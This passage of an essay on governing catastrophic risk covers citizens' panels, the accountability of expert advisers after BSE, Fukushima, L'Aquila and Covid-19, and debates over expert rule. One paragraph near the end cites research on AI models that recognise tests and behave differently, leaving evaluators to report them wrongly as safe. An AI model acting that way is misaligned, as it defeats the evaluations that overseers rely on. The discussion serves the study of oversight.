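The city manager appointed eight residents, none of whom did recombinant DNA research:

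- Daniel Hayes, the chairman, a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business
- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor
- Mary Nicoloro, a community activist
- Sister Mary Lucille Banach, a nun and hospital administrator
- Constance Hughes, a nurse and social worker
- John Brusch, a physician
- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
- Sheldon Krimsky, a university teacher with training in physics and philosophy

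They met about twice a week for four months and heard roughly 75 hours of testimony. At first, most of them did not understand many of the technical terms. They visited laboratories, questioned scientists on both sides and staged a mock trial in which opposing experts argued before them and cross-examined one another. Unlike Pamuk's jurors, they could also call witnesses back and write their own compromise.

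In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the National Institutes of Health's safety guidelines, with extra precautions. It wanted laboratories to train their staff, prepare safety manuals and use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory for P3 experiments. It also wanted researchers to confirm the bacteria's strain, test their resistance to antibiotics and monitor whether they survived in laboratory workers' intestines. For oversight, the board recommended a community representative on each institution's safety committee, a city committee, and a federal law that would cover private companies, which the guidelines did not bind.

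The council turned most of this into an ordinance in February 1977, the first American local law on recombinant DNA. In 1981, when companies wanted to work in the city, it extended the rules to commercial laboratories. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest biotechnology centres. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped attract companies, and the clear rules may have helped too, as supporters of the board often say.

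Later experience has supported the board's main judgement. Recombinant DNA research has caused no known epidemic, and federal officials relaxed their guidelines within a few years. In hindsight, some of the extra precautions were probably unnecessary, but they burdened research far less than a ban would have. The review delayed some experiments for about seven months.

The board's task was easier than most because it had one local question to answer, plenty of time and a council that could act on its answer. Scientists also had a strong reason to explain themselves, because the alternative was a ban. The board was not a random sample, and three or four of its eight members had professional training that helped them. Its success shows what a small, carefully chosen group of non-specialists can do, which is somewhat different from what an average jury can do.

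### Consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies

Denmark made lay review a regular practice. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a public body with close links to parliament, ran consensus conferences on subjects such as gene technology and food irradiation. *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) describes the procedure. The organisers recruit 14 to 16 citizens of varied backgrounds. They also recruit six to eight experts for a planning committee, which checks that the project covers the relevant disciplines. The citizens read introductory material, often written by a science journalist, and draft their own questions. They choose experts from the committee's list, question them in public and write a joint report.

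After the first conference, the Danish parliament kept animal gene technology out of a national research programme, as the citizens had wanted. Organisers around the world had held about 50 such conferences by 2002. Although the board was admired, the Danish state stopped funding it at the end of 2011 to save money, and it became a private foundation.

In 2003 a Danish citizens' panel examined a method of analysis instead of a technology. The subject was environmental economics, including the use of cost-benefit analysis to set policy. Blok found that the economists defended themselves poorly because they did not reflect on the values in their own methods. He suggests that such events are also "expert dissent conferences" because they expose disagreements among experts. However, a panel can hear only the dissent that the organisers choose to include. The citizens also deliberate in private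 without a record, so outsiders cannot tell who changed their minds or why.

South Korea provides much better evidence on changes of opinion. In 2017 its government suspended work on two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked a citizens' panel whether to finish them. The organisers selected about 500 people to match the public in age, sex and opinion. The panel studied material from both sides for a month and then met for three days, and 471 people completed the process.

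| Opinion on the two reactors | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Finish them | 36.6% | 59.5% |
| Cancel them | 27.6% | 40.5% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | No such option |

Both camps grew as undecided members made up their minds, but the supporters gained nearly twice as much. The government finished the reactors, although the president had campaigned against them. Of the panel, 53 per cent also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. The members evidently distinguished between abandoning two expensive, partly built reactors and planning new ones.

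Citizens' panels on AI have had less power. Belgium convened 60 randomly selected residents in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, and asked what role they wanted AI to play in Europe. They met over three weekends and gave their recommendations to the government, which had not promised to adopt them. In 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised a forum with technology companies, including Meta, on how AI agents should behave. Companies can use such a forum to learn what users will accept. But a company that helps choose the subject is unlikely to ask whether it should stop building more powerful models, and it has no duty to act on the answer.

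### Dahl's thousand citizens

Robert Dahl proposed, in his 1985 book on nuclear weapons and again in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), that about a thousand randomly chosen citizens study one issue for perhaps a year and then announce their conclusions. He called the group a "minipopulus". Its members could meet mostly remotely, hold hearings, commission research and ask specialists for help. One group might set the agenda while others each studied a single issue. They would advise legislatures without replacing them. Dahl thought their judgement would show what the public would want if it had the time to learn.

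A panel's size affects how reliably its vote reflects the public's view. If the public is evenly divided, a random panel of 15 people has about a 30 per cent chance of splitting at least two to one. In a random group of 1,000, the chance of a split of at least 55 to 45 is below one in 500. A small Danish panel can therefore produce good questions and arguments, but its vote is a poor guide to what an informed public would decide.

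Dahl's group also has weaknesses. Many people would refuse to serve for a year unless the law required it, and those who accepted might differ from those who refused. Members would depend on the specialists who briefed them, so a biased staff could mislead all thousand. Adversary hearings would therefore fit well in Dahl's scheme, where citizens could question several rival experts and reject the choices they were offered. Harvey Brooks, who had criticised Weinberg's definition of trans-science, also favoured lay juries or citizens' commissions, but Fiorino reports that he wanted them only for cases in which "appeal from the experts becomes necessary".

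### Openness and reactor safety

Weinberg's belief that openness made American reactors safer than Soviet ones is the boldest claim that public debate reduces catastrophic risk. His main evidence was that early Soviet pressurised-water reactors lacked containment shells. Soviet engineers thought their cooling systems were rugged enough to make shells unnecessary, and doubted that a shell would hold in a very severe accident.

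Later accidents seem to support Weinberg. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material from the melted core. The Chernobyl reactor had no full containment, and its explosion in 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. But it was a different type of reactor from those Weinberg compared, and an ordinary containment building might not have survived the explosion.

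The timing is a more serious problem for his claim. American engineers were building containment shells by the early 1950s, when the nuclear programme was still largely secret and few outsiders took part in licensing. Weinberg's alternative explanation, the influence of the reactor safety committee, fits those dates better. Foreign customers may also have contributed to the Soviet change of policy. Finland, which began building a Soviet-designed plant in 1971, insisted on Western-style containment.

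How each country handled known flaws is better evidence that openness improves safety. The American hearings on emergency cooling brought out experts' doubts and led to stricter rules. In 1983, Soviet engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that inserting the control rods in a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly increase its power. The designers did not fix the flaw before the Chernobyl accident, and the operators there did not understand how dangerous it was. Independent critics with access to the test results could have pressed for a repair. Openness probably made American reactors safer, but more by exposing weaknesses in existing safeguards than by producing the containment shells.

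Weinberg also warned that when engineers discuss an unlikely accident in public, each step towards it begins to sound plausible, and people forget how many steps must coincide. He thought this was why American reactors were "loaded down with safety system added to safety system", though on balance he considered the emphasis on safety an advantage. Extra systems cost money and can add new ways for a plant to fail.

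His worry is well founded for people who meet a remote danger in a headline, but less so for people who study it for weeks. The Cambridge board began amid talk of new plagues and ended by allowing the research, and the Korean panel became more favourable to finishing the reactors. Study does not always reassure people, since Denmark's first panel wanted restrictions. A government that fears public panic would therefore do better to publish the estimate with the steps behind it, and give a group of citizens the time and staff to question both, than to stay silent.

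## Holding advisers to account when advice fails

Citizens' panels question experts before a government decides, but somebody also has to question them afterwards if a reactor melts down or an epidemic kills more people than expected. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court or professional body. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

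Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, thinks the consequences involved in accountability only need to be possible, and he counts bad publicity as one. An actor who cannot face any consequ
ences is merely supplying information. Publishing a committee's minutes is also not accountability in his sense, because nobody has to answer questions about them.

His three stages apply to advisers and ministers alike, but the two owe different things:

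| | Adviser | Minister |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What the evidence showed, how uncertain it was and who disagreed | What advice arrived, and what else influenced the decision |
| Debate | Questions about methods, mainly from other experts | Questions about the choice, mainly from legislators and voters |
| Judgement | Was the work competent and honest? | Was the choice defensible, given the advice? |
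| Possible consequences | Loss of reputation or post | Loss of office |

It is often hard to tell who contributed what to a failure. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, or its head, or every member equally, or each person for their own part. Bovens considers the last option the fairest, but it requires a record of who said what, which a committee lacks if it keeps only an agreed text.

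### Why results are a poor test

Suppose one adviser puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The chance of n years without an accident at one reactor is (1 − p)^n, where p is the yearly chance of an accident. For a single-reactor plant over 40 years, that is 0.996 on the first estimate and 0.961 on the second. Both estimates make 40 accident-free years very likely, so the plant's owner cannot cite such a record as proof that the second adviser was alarmist.

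A longer record can distinguish between the two estimates. The chance of 5,000 reactor-years without an accident is 0.61 on the first estimate but only 0.007 on the second, so such a record would make the second adviser look wrong. But producing it would take 125 equally safe plants running for 40 years each, and few dangerous technologies have a comparable record.

An accident is more informative than a quiet period. The chance of at least one accident in 40 years at a single plant is 0.4 per cent on the first adviser's estimate and 3.9 per cent on the second's, so an accident would favour the second estimate by about ten to one. It would not show that the first adviser had been careless. Even if the first estimate were exactly right, 250 plants running for 40 years each would have one accident on average, and the public might well blame an adviser who had made no mistake.

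Forums therefore have to judge a one-off forecast of catastrophe by how the adviser made it. They can ask whether the adviser used the available evidence, tested the main assumptions, stated the uncertainty, recorded objections and revised the estimate when new evidence arrived. It is best to ask before an accident, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary ten weeks before Three Mile Island. Investigators who start after a disaster already know the outcome, which makes old warnings look clearer than they did at the time.

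### BSE and the missing caveat

In 1986 British government vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle. A working party under the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood advised in February 1989 that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. It added that if this judgement was wrong, the implications would be extremely serious.

Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance and mostly dropped the caveat. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new human disease, variant CJD, which went on to kill 178 people in Britain.

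In October 2000, a public inquiry led by the judge Nicholas Phillips found that people had cited the working party's provisional opinion as if it were scientific certainty. Those in authority had seen the potential risk, but "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen", according to a passage quoted by The Independent. The inquiry also found that advisory committees had repeatedly softened their assessments for fear of alarming the public.

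Southwood's group had adjusted its advice in another way, by allowing for what it thought ministers would accept. It recommended keeping cattle brains and similar offal out of baby food but not other food, and Southwood later said it had thought a general ban was a "no-goer" with the agriculture ministry. Ministers who read the report could not tell that the group had made this adjustment.

Scientists had taken much of the public blame for a decade. The inquiry instead named nearly 30 senior civil servants and eight former ministers, according to Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*. The politicians had already left office, so the main consequence for them was embarrassment.

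Earlier in 2000, the government had set up a Food Standards Agency, which took over responsibility for food safety from the ministry that also promoted farming. But Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, one of the inquiry's three members, complained in 2001 that officials had overlooked its other lessons when foot and mouth disease broke out that year. He feared that the 16-volume report would become a "£26m doorstop", Just Food reported.

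### Fukushima and a regulator close to industry

In July 2002, seismologists advising the Japanese government put the chance of a large earthquake and tsunami along a long stretch of the Pacific coast at about 20 per cent within 30 years. In 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) used this work to calculate that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant. TEPCO had based the plant's defences on a wave of 5.7 metres. Managers asked an engineering society to study the method further and did not give the regulator the new figure until 7 March 2011. The tsunami struck four days later, and three reactor cores melted.

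For years the industry and the government had told the public that a severe nuclear accident could not happen in Japan. In July 2012, a parliamentary commission chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a professor of medicine, concluded that the Fukushima disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power and depended on the companies for expertise. Safety officials had told plant operators they need not plan for a long loss of all electrical power, and had then asked the operators to write the justification. A separate government committee under the engineer Yotaro Hatamura also criticised TEPCO and the regulators for believing too readily that the plants were safe.

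Kurokawa wrote that the fundamental causes lay in Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority, and that other Japanese people in the same posts might have done no better. The American political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming a culture lets individuals escape responsibility. He had a point, since particular managers received the 15.7-metre estimate and decided how to respond.

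The courts found it hard to turn that into personal liability. A Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of professional negligence in 2019, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of the two who were still alive. Another court had ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in damages, but an appeal court overturned that order in June 2025. The more lasting change came in September 2012, when Japan replaced the regulator with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the industry ministry, so safety officials no longer worked for a ministry that promoted nuclear power.

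### The L'Aquila prosecutions

The trials that followed the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, are the main precedent on whether giving bad advice can be a crime. Small tremors had shaken the town for months before the earthquake. On 31 March the government's Major Risks Commission met there, and Enzo Boschi, head of the national geophysics institute, said that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule one out.

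That assessment was defensible but not very helpful. A swarm of tremors can make a strong earthquake a hundred times more likely than usual and still leave the chance below 1 per cent, and residents of old stone houses might have wanted to know both facts.

In a television interview before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, said the scientific community had told him there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the reporter suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine. On 6 April a magnitude-6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

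Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths. According to Eos, they accused the men of failing to assess the risk adequately and falsely reassuring the town, not simply of failing to predict an earthquake. Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* reports that prosecutors argued De Bernardinis's statements persuaded residents to sleep indoors that night.

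In October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, as if they had shared one responsibility. On 10 November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended (Mackinnon, 2014). The Scientist reported that the judges found a proven link between an expert's words and the victims' actions only in his case. According to INGV, Boschi's former institute, Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals on 20 November 2015. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (*Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, Physics Today, 2015), and none of the seven served the six-year sentence.

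The final outcome matches Bovens's preference for judging each person by their own part. The official who claimed scientific support for a false reassurance was held liable, while the scientists, whose assessment was defensible, were cleared. But their acquittal does not mean they served the town well, since none of them publicly corrected De Bernardinis in the six days before the earthquake. After the appeal ruling, residents outside the courtroom shouted "shame" and said the state had acquitted itself, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*.

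The head of the Major Risks Commission resigned in protest at the 2012 verdict. More usefully, an international panel that the Italian government convened after the earthquake recommended publishing short-term earthquake probabilities regularly, so that officials would not have to choose between reassurance and alarm.

### The Covid-19 Inquiry

Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, examined scientific advice in much more detail than the Italian courts did. Between January 2020 and February 2022, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) met 105 times and drew on more than 350 scientists. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025) found that SAGE gave high-quality advice under intense pressure.

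She was harsher about the four governments of the United Kingdom, whose response was often "too little, too late". According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), modelling suggests that locking down England one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in the first wave. The inquiry also found that ministers eased most restrictions in England in July 2020 against advice that this was high-risk, and imposed only weak restrictions that autumn despite warnings. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports the inquiry's finding that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, gave misleading assurances about his department's readiness and that its top official, Chris Wormald, failed to correct them.

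The advisers had also made serious mistakes. According to the BBC, they admitted to the inquiry that they had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. The chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, said they had been "wrong" to think that limited measures could be timed precisely enough to produce a manageable wave. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who modelled the epidemic, said his group had been slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March because it was unclear whether they were politically acceptable. Southwood's group had made a similar guess about ministers 31 years earlier.

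Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complained that Hallett did not ask why advisers had left wrong assumptions unchallenged. Carl Heneghan had a side in the dispute, as he was one of the dissenting scientists whom Prime Minister Boris Johnson consulted in September 2020. The criticism is partly fair. Hallett did find that organisers chose experts largely from people they already knew, and that a lack of diversity could weaken challenge. But she treated these as weaknesses in a system that worked well, and said much less about how they might have contributed to the errors of February and March.

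The minutes make that hard to establish, because they recorded a consensus and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, another epidemiologist, told the inquiry that this gave ministers too limited a set of options. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, replied that he and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed ministers in person. Those briefings helped the people who attended, but an investigator cannot check from the minutes what was said in them.

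Ministers said they were "following the science", or some version of the phrase, at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020, while SAGE's minutes were still secret. Hallett concluded that the phrase obscured ministers' accountability by implying that scientists had dictated the decisions. The government never published its economic advice as it did its scientific advice, which added to the impression that scientists alone were in charge.

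Newspapers and politicians also attacked the modellers for predictions they had not made. In autumn 2020 ministers used "reasonable worst-case" scenarios to help justify a second lockdown. These scenarios described what could happen if nobody took countermeasures. The government then took countermeasures, and when the worst case did not happen, critics treated the scenarios as failed predictions.

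### Too few consequences or too many

An adviser who never has to answer for mistakes can be careless or tell a patron what the patron wants to hear. Harsh consequences for mistakes cause different problems. The threshold for warning a minister helps to explain them. If a missed danger would do the public 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, an adviser who thinks only of the public should warn the minister when the chance of danger is above 1 per cent.

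But advisers also consider how each mistake would affect them personally. An adviser who could go to prison for missing a danger might consider that 9,999 times worse than raising a false alarm, and would warn even if the chance of danger were only 1 in 10,000. Another might lose a consultancy over a false alarm but expect to share the blame for a disaster with many colleagues. If the two seem equally bad, this adviser will stay silent until the danger is more likely than not.

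A third adviser can avoid both mistakes by being vague. The statement that nobody can rule out a strong earthquake is true at almost any probability, so it protects the adviser but tells residents very little.

Scientists warned during the L'Aquila case that the threat of prosecution would deter experts from helping governments prepare for earthquakes, according to JURIST's *Italy court overturns manslaughter convictions of six scientists* (2014). Some evidence suggests that officials also became overcautious. In January 2013, three months after the first verdict, Italian authorities warned people in Garfagnana, a district of Tuscany, that a stronger earthquake might follow a recent tremor. Thousands spent the night outside their homes, but no strong earthquake came. The warning may have been reasonable, and one false alarm is not enough to show that fear of prosecution caused it.

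British advisers faced punishment from strangers during the pandemic. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park, and he needed close police protection for nine months. Jonathan Van-Tam, his deputy, told the inquiry that people had threatened to cut his family's throats. Devi Sridhar, who advised the Scottish government, said she did not know whether she would serve again. Such abuse is the opposite of accountability in Bovens's sense, because the abusers do not question the advisers or listen to their explanations.

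Consequences should therefore depend on how an adviser behaved. For an honest mistake, publicly correcting the record and explaining the error is usually enough. Carelessness or an undisclosed interest can justify removing someone from a committee. Criminal law is best kept for people who knowingly mislead the public or hide a danger. Under a similar rule in American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations normally escape a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or deliberate acts.

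### What governments can change

The first remedy is to publish advice while people can still use it. On 21 September 2020 SAGE listed a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown among the measures ministers should consider at once, but ministers did not adopt it. The public learned of this gap between advice and policy when the minutes appeared on 12 October, and the next day the leader of the opposition called for a circuit breaker. Ministers then had to defend their own choice instead of citing the science.

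Publishing advice can also expose advisers to abuse, as the official who ran SAGE's secretariat told the Covid inquiry (openDemocracy, *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*). Whitty favoured publishing advice by default but worried about releasing advisers' names. A government could publish the advice and the reasoning at once and withhold the names of people at risk until later, as long as it keeps a full record for a later inquiry.

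Hallett recommended that governments routinely publish technical advice and minutes in an emergency, with exceptions such as national security and personal safety. The UK Government (2026) replied in March that it would try to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, but that the government of the day must weigh the risks of disclosure against factors including "public opinion". The security exceptions are reasonable, but considering public opinion could let a government withhold advice because voters would agree with the advisers.

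It would help if ministers gave written reasons when they depart from advice. British principles adopted in 2010 say ministers should publicly explain any decision that is inconsistent with scientific advice, but no court enforces the principles. American law is stricter about nuclear weapons plants. An independent safety board makes public recommendations to the energy secretary, who must accept or reject each one in writing and publish the response. A duty to respond works only if the advice is specific enough to reject, which is one reason to adopt Hallett's proposal that advisers set out a menu of options and state their confidence in each finding.

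Advisers also need to hear how ministers used their advice. James Rubin, who chaired SAGE's group on behaviour, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Advisers can correct a misreading of their work, as Southwood's group might have done, only if they learn how it was used.

Protecting dissent gives investigators the record they need to distinguish one adviser's conduct from another's. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees file a formal "differing professional opinion", which a panel must examine and a senior manager must answer. Minority reports can serve the same purpose in advisory committees. Outside scientists also need practical support, since most of SAGE's participants were unpaid. The British government has promised to update their terms and security advice by 2027 and to produce guidance on compensating their employers.

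Finally, governments can set a date for reviewing each important forecast, list its assumptions, and appoint a reviewer who did not make it. If Japan's regulator had been independent and had required a new tsunami estimate every two years, TEPCO would have had to disclose the 15.7-metre figure by 2010.

Tests of AI systems need especially frequent reviews. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure alone cannot deal with models that recognise a test and behave differently, since even full access to a model's internal workings may not reveal how it will act elsewhere. An honest and careful evaluator may therefore wrongly report that a model is safe. Reviewers could judge that evaluator fairly only if the evaluator had explained in the original report how the tests checked whether the model was behaving differently, and how much that check might have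 missed.

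## Whether experts can be trusted to decide

Accountability may improve advice, but ministers can still reject it, as they did in Britain in September 2020. Some people would therefore let experts make the decisions. Christensen and colleagues describe calls during the pandemic to suspend politics so that medical experts could choose public health measures. Some environmentalists would leave climate policy to panels of scientists, and some economists would have expert councils set taxes.

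### The case for expert rule

The argument for letting experts decide is more persuasive for catastrophic risk than for taxes. Voters can replace a government that sets a bad tax, and the next government can repeal it, but no government can undo an engineered plague. The facts about catastrophic risks are also hard to learn, and voters have little reason to try. In an electorate of millions, one vote almost never changes the result, so a citizen who spends a month studying reactor safety gains almost no influence.

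Politicians also have reasons to ignore remote dangers. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, a president who does nothing about it has a 96 per cent chance of finishing a four-year term before it happens. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. By their estimate, a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

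The American philosopher Jason Brennan argued in *Against Democracy* (2016) that ignorant voting wrongs other people. Jurors who convict a defendant without listening to the evidence violate that person's rights, even if they happen to guess correctly. Voters also impose their choices on others by force, so Brennan thinks people have a right that those who make high-stakes decisions for them do so competently and in good faith. He calls a system that distributes political power partly by knowledge an "epistocracy", and considers several versions:

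- Citizens must pass a test of basic political knowledge before they can vote.
- Everyone has a vote, and people who pass the test get extra votes.
- Everyone votes for an ordinary legislature, but a council of people who have passed a demanding exam can veto its laws.
- Everyone votes and takes a quiz. Statisticians then estimate how the same public would have voted if everyone had got full marks, and that estimate decides the result.

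These systems would keep elections and civil liberties, so Brennan is not proposing guardianship.

Defenders of equal votes sometimes reply with a theorem by Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If 10,001 people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each person's chance is 49 per cent, that figure falls to about 2 per cent. Brennan thinks voters often make the same mistakes, which would make a large electorate reliably wrong. With an unfamiliar technology, nobody can tell in advance whether voters' chance of being right is above or below 50 per cent.

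Brennan's own remedy depends on the test. A citizen who can name the finance minister may know nothing about how viruses spread, and Kahan's experiments suggest that people who are good with numbers can be good at defending their own side. Whoever writes the questions also has power over the result, and Southern US states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until 1965. Brennan replies that such abuses don't rule out a fair test, and the statistical version is meant to stop richer or better-educated groups from gaining influence. But voters would have to trust a statistical model most of them could not check.

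### Why knowledge does not confer authority

David Estlund, another American philosopher, accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people are better at finding them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he denies that this ability gives them a right to rule. A citizen can tell the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a patient should stop drinking, but has no right to force the patient to stop.

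Estlund thinks people who use political power must be able to justify it in terms that all reasonable citizens could accept, but reasonable citizens disagree about who the experts are. If educated people had extra votes, for instance, others could reasonably suspect them of sharing biases that nobody has yet identified. Their objection would hold even if the suspicion were false.

He thinks accuracy matters, because a government that cared only about fairness could decide everything by tossing a coin. He argues that democratic decisions have authority partly because public discussion and voting tend to produce better decisions than chance. This argument is open to objection on technical questions, where voters might do worse than chance. Brennan adds that a majority, too, needs a right to rule, and that an ignorant majority has a poor claim to it. Equal voting at least doesn't require anyone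 to accept other citizens as their political superiors, but this cannot justify every decision a majority makes.

Estlund allows that a flight attendant organising help after a plane crash can have authority over a passenger who never agreed to obey. Supporters of expert rule could compare an approaching catastrophe to the crash, but the passengers can all see the wreckage, while experts on AI disagree about whether there is an emergency at all. The attendant's authority also ends when the rescuers arrive, while guardianship by experts is permanent.

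### Dahl's case against guardians

Robert Dahl raised a more basic doubt about whether guardians would know better. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the book from which he took his lecture in Chile, he tested guardianship on the subject that seemed to suit it best, because few subjects are as complex as nuclear strategy and none has such terrible consequences. His argument has six main steps, some of which hold up better than others if experts do predict more accurately than voters.

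**The choices are moral as well as technical.** Dahl listed questions that no weapons specialist can settle: whether nuclear war can ever be right, whether a government may threaten nuclear war to prevent it, when it may use the weapons, what it may target, and when it should surrender instead. In a German defence ministry war game in 1962, the planners chose only military targets, but the estimated death toll was 10 to 15 million. Dahl saw no reason to think that the few people who made nuclear policy were especially good at moral judgements, and suspected that their training might even dull their moral sense.

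Better predictions do not weaken this step. Someone who knew exactly how many people would die in an attack on each target would still have to decide whether to attack it. Specialists in ethics may be no better qualified to make that decision. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral dilemmas swayed professional philosophers about as much as they swayed other people.

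**Specialists know too little outside their own fields.** Dahl rejected Plato's view that rulers could master a single science of government, and denied that any such science exists. He suggested testing anyone who claims to have mastered it by asking them to explain what they would do in a dozen areas of policy and having experts in each area examine the answers.

A well-chosen committee could pass Dahl's test more easily than one person, so this step of the argument is weaker against it. But the committee must still combine what its members know. Christensen and colleagues recall that during the pandemic, epidemiologists saw mass demonstrations as a way for the virus to spread, lawyers saw people exercising their rights, and some political scientists saw democratic participation. No specialist can tell such a committee how many infections to accept in order to let a demonstration go ahead.

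**Technical judgements rest on untested assumptions.** Dahl's main example is the American decision to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a missile in its silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker can target only 500 silos, even if it fires every missile. With three, it can target all 1,000 silos using 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve, which gives both sides a reason to fire first.

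Critics warned that the Soviet Union would copy the new missiles, and it did. By the time Dahl was writing, the Pentagon was suggesting that both countries go back to missiles with one warhead. Henry Kissinger, who was President Nixon's national security adviser when deployment began in 1970, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications more carefully.

Dahl credited the critics' common sense, but they included weapons scientists such as Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. The example therefore shows why elected politicians should hear rival experts, not that ordinary people predict better than experts. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to ask Nixon to propose a mutual freeze on new strategic weapons, but the United States deployed the missiles two months later.

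Errors are harder to catch when most of a field shares them. Benoît Pelopidas's *The Oracles of Proliferation* examined American experts on the spread of nuclear weapons since the 1960s. The word "proliferation" comes from biology, where it describes cells multiplying. Pelopidas argues that it distorts history by making the spread of the weapons look like the natural course of events, and that most experts accepted this account without question. Their authority helped limit governments to changing the scale or pace of existing policies.

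Some forecasts were too gloomy. President Kennedy said in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now, and South Africa built a small arsenal but dismantled it. The warnings encouraged governments to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and so may have helped to prevent the spread they predicted. A wrong forecast is therefore not proof of bias. Pelopidas's charge that the metaphor narrowed the options is more serious, because a panel of the best-regarded experts in a field would share the field's assumptions. Politicians can seek advice from outside the field, but nobody could make guardians do so.

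**Uncertainty reduces the expert's advantage.** Dahl cited Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment, in which rewording the options reversed experts' choices as readily as other people's. In real decisions the probabilities are also unknown, and choosing means trading one good thing for another, such as lives for liberty. Dahl concluded that in such decisions experts' greater competence shrinks until it disappears.

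This argument goes too far if experts predict better than voters, because experts can still rule out an option that is worse in every respect, such as a vaccine that costs more and protects fewer people. The disease experiment also counts against voters, since it shows that both experts and voters are inconsistent. It supports Dahl only when the remaining options are better in some ways and worse in others, as his two nuclear strategies were.

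**Nobody can guarantee the guardians' virtue.** Guardians would have to want the public good and keep wanting it once nobody could remove them. Dahl cited Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt, and John Stuart Mill's view that people's interests are safe only when they can defend those interests themselves. Skill at forecasting does not protect the public, because it can help a selfish ruler do more harm.

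Dahl also observed that people who report to powerful rulers distort the information they pass on. Experts who predict well as advisers may predict badly once they become rulers, because their subordinates are afraid to bring them bad news.

**Nobody knows how to choose guardians.** Dahl found no satisfactory way to identify them, train them or remove those who fail. He acknowledged that the Republic of Venice had once made something like guardianship work, but thought the conditions that allowed it no longer existed. Forecasting tournaments can now identify people who are good at predicting events up to about a year ahead, but they can't test how someone would behave with unlimited power. Selecting guardians would also require judges, and whoever chose the judges would be choosing the rulers.

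Dahl ended with two general arguments for democracy, and both are weaker when the danger is extinction. He wrote that a people who make mistakes can learn from them, but that is impossible if the mistake kills everyone. He also argued that a bad democracy is a misfortune while a bad dictatorship is an abomination, so a prudent person should choose democracy to avoid the worst outcome. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than tyranny could use the same reasoning to choose guardians.

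Anyone who wants experts to decide without democratic control would need evidence that unaccountable rulers take fewer catastrophic risks. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Democracies have also taken terrible risks, but the Soviet government could hide the cause of the deaths for more than a decade partly because no legislature or newspaper could force an inquiry.

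### Delegating power and giving it up

Dahl accepted some decisions by experts. He distinguished delegation, in which elected institutions give a body limited authority that they can supervise and take back, from what he called alienating authority, which means giving it up permanently. People who have alienated their authority to guardians can recover it only by revolution.

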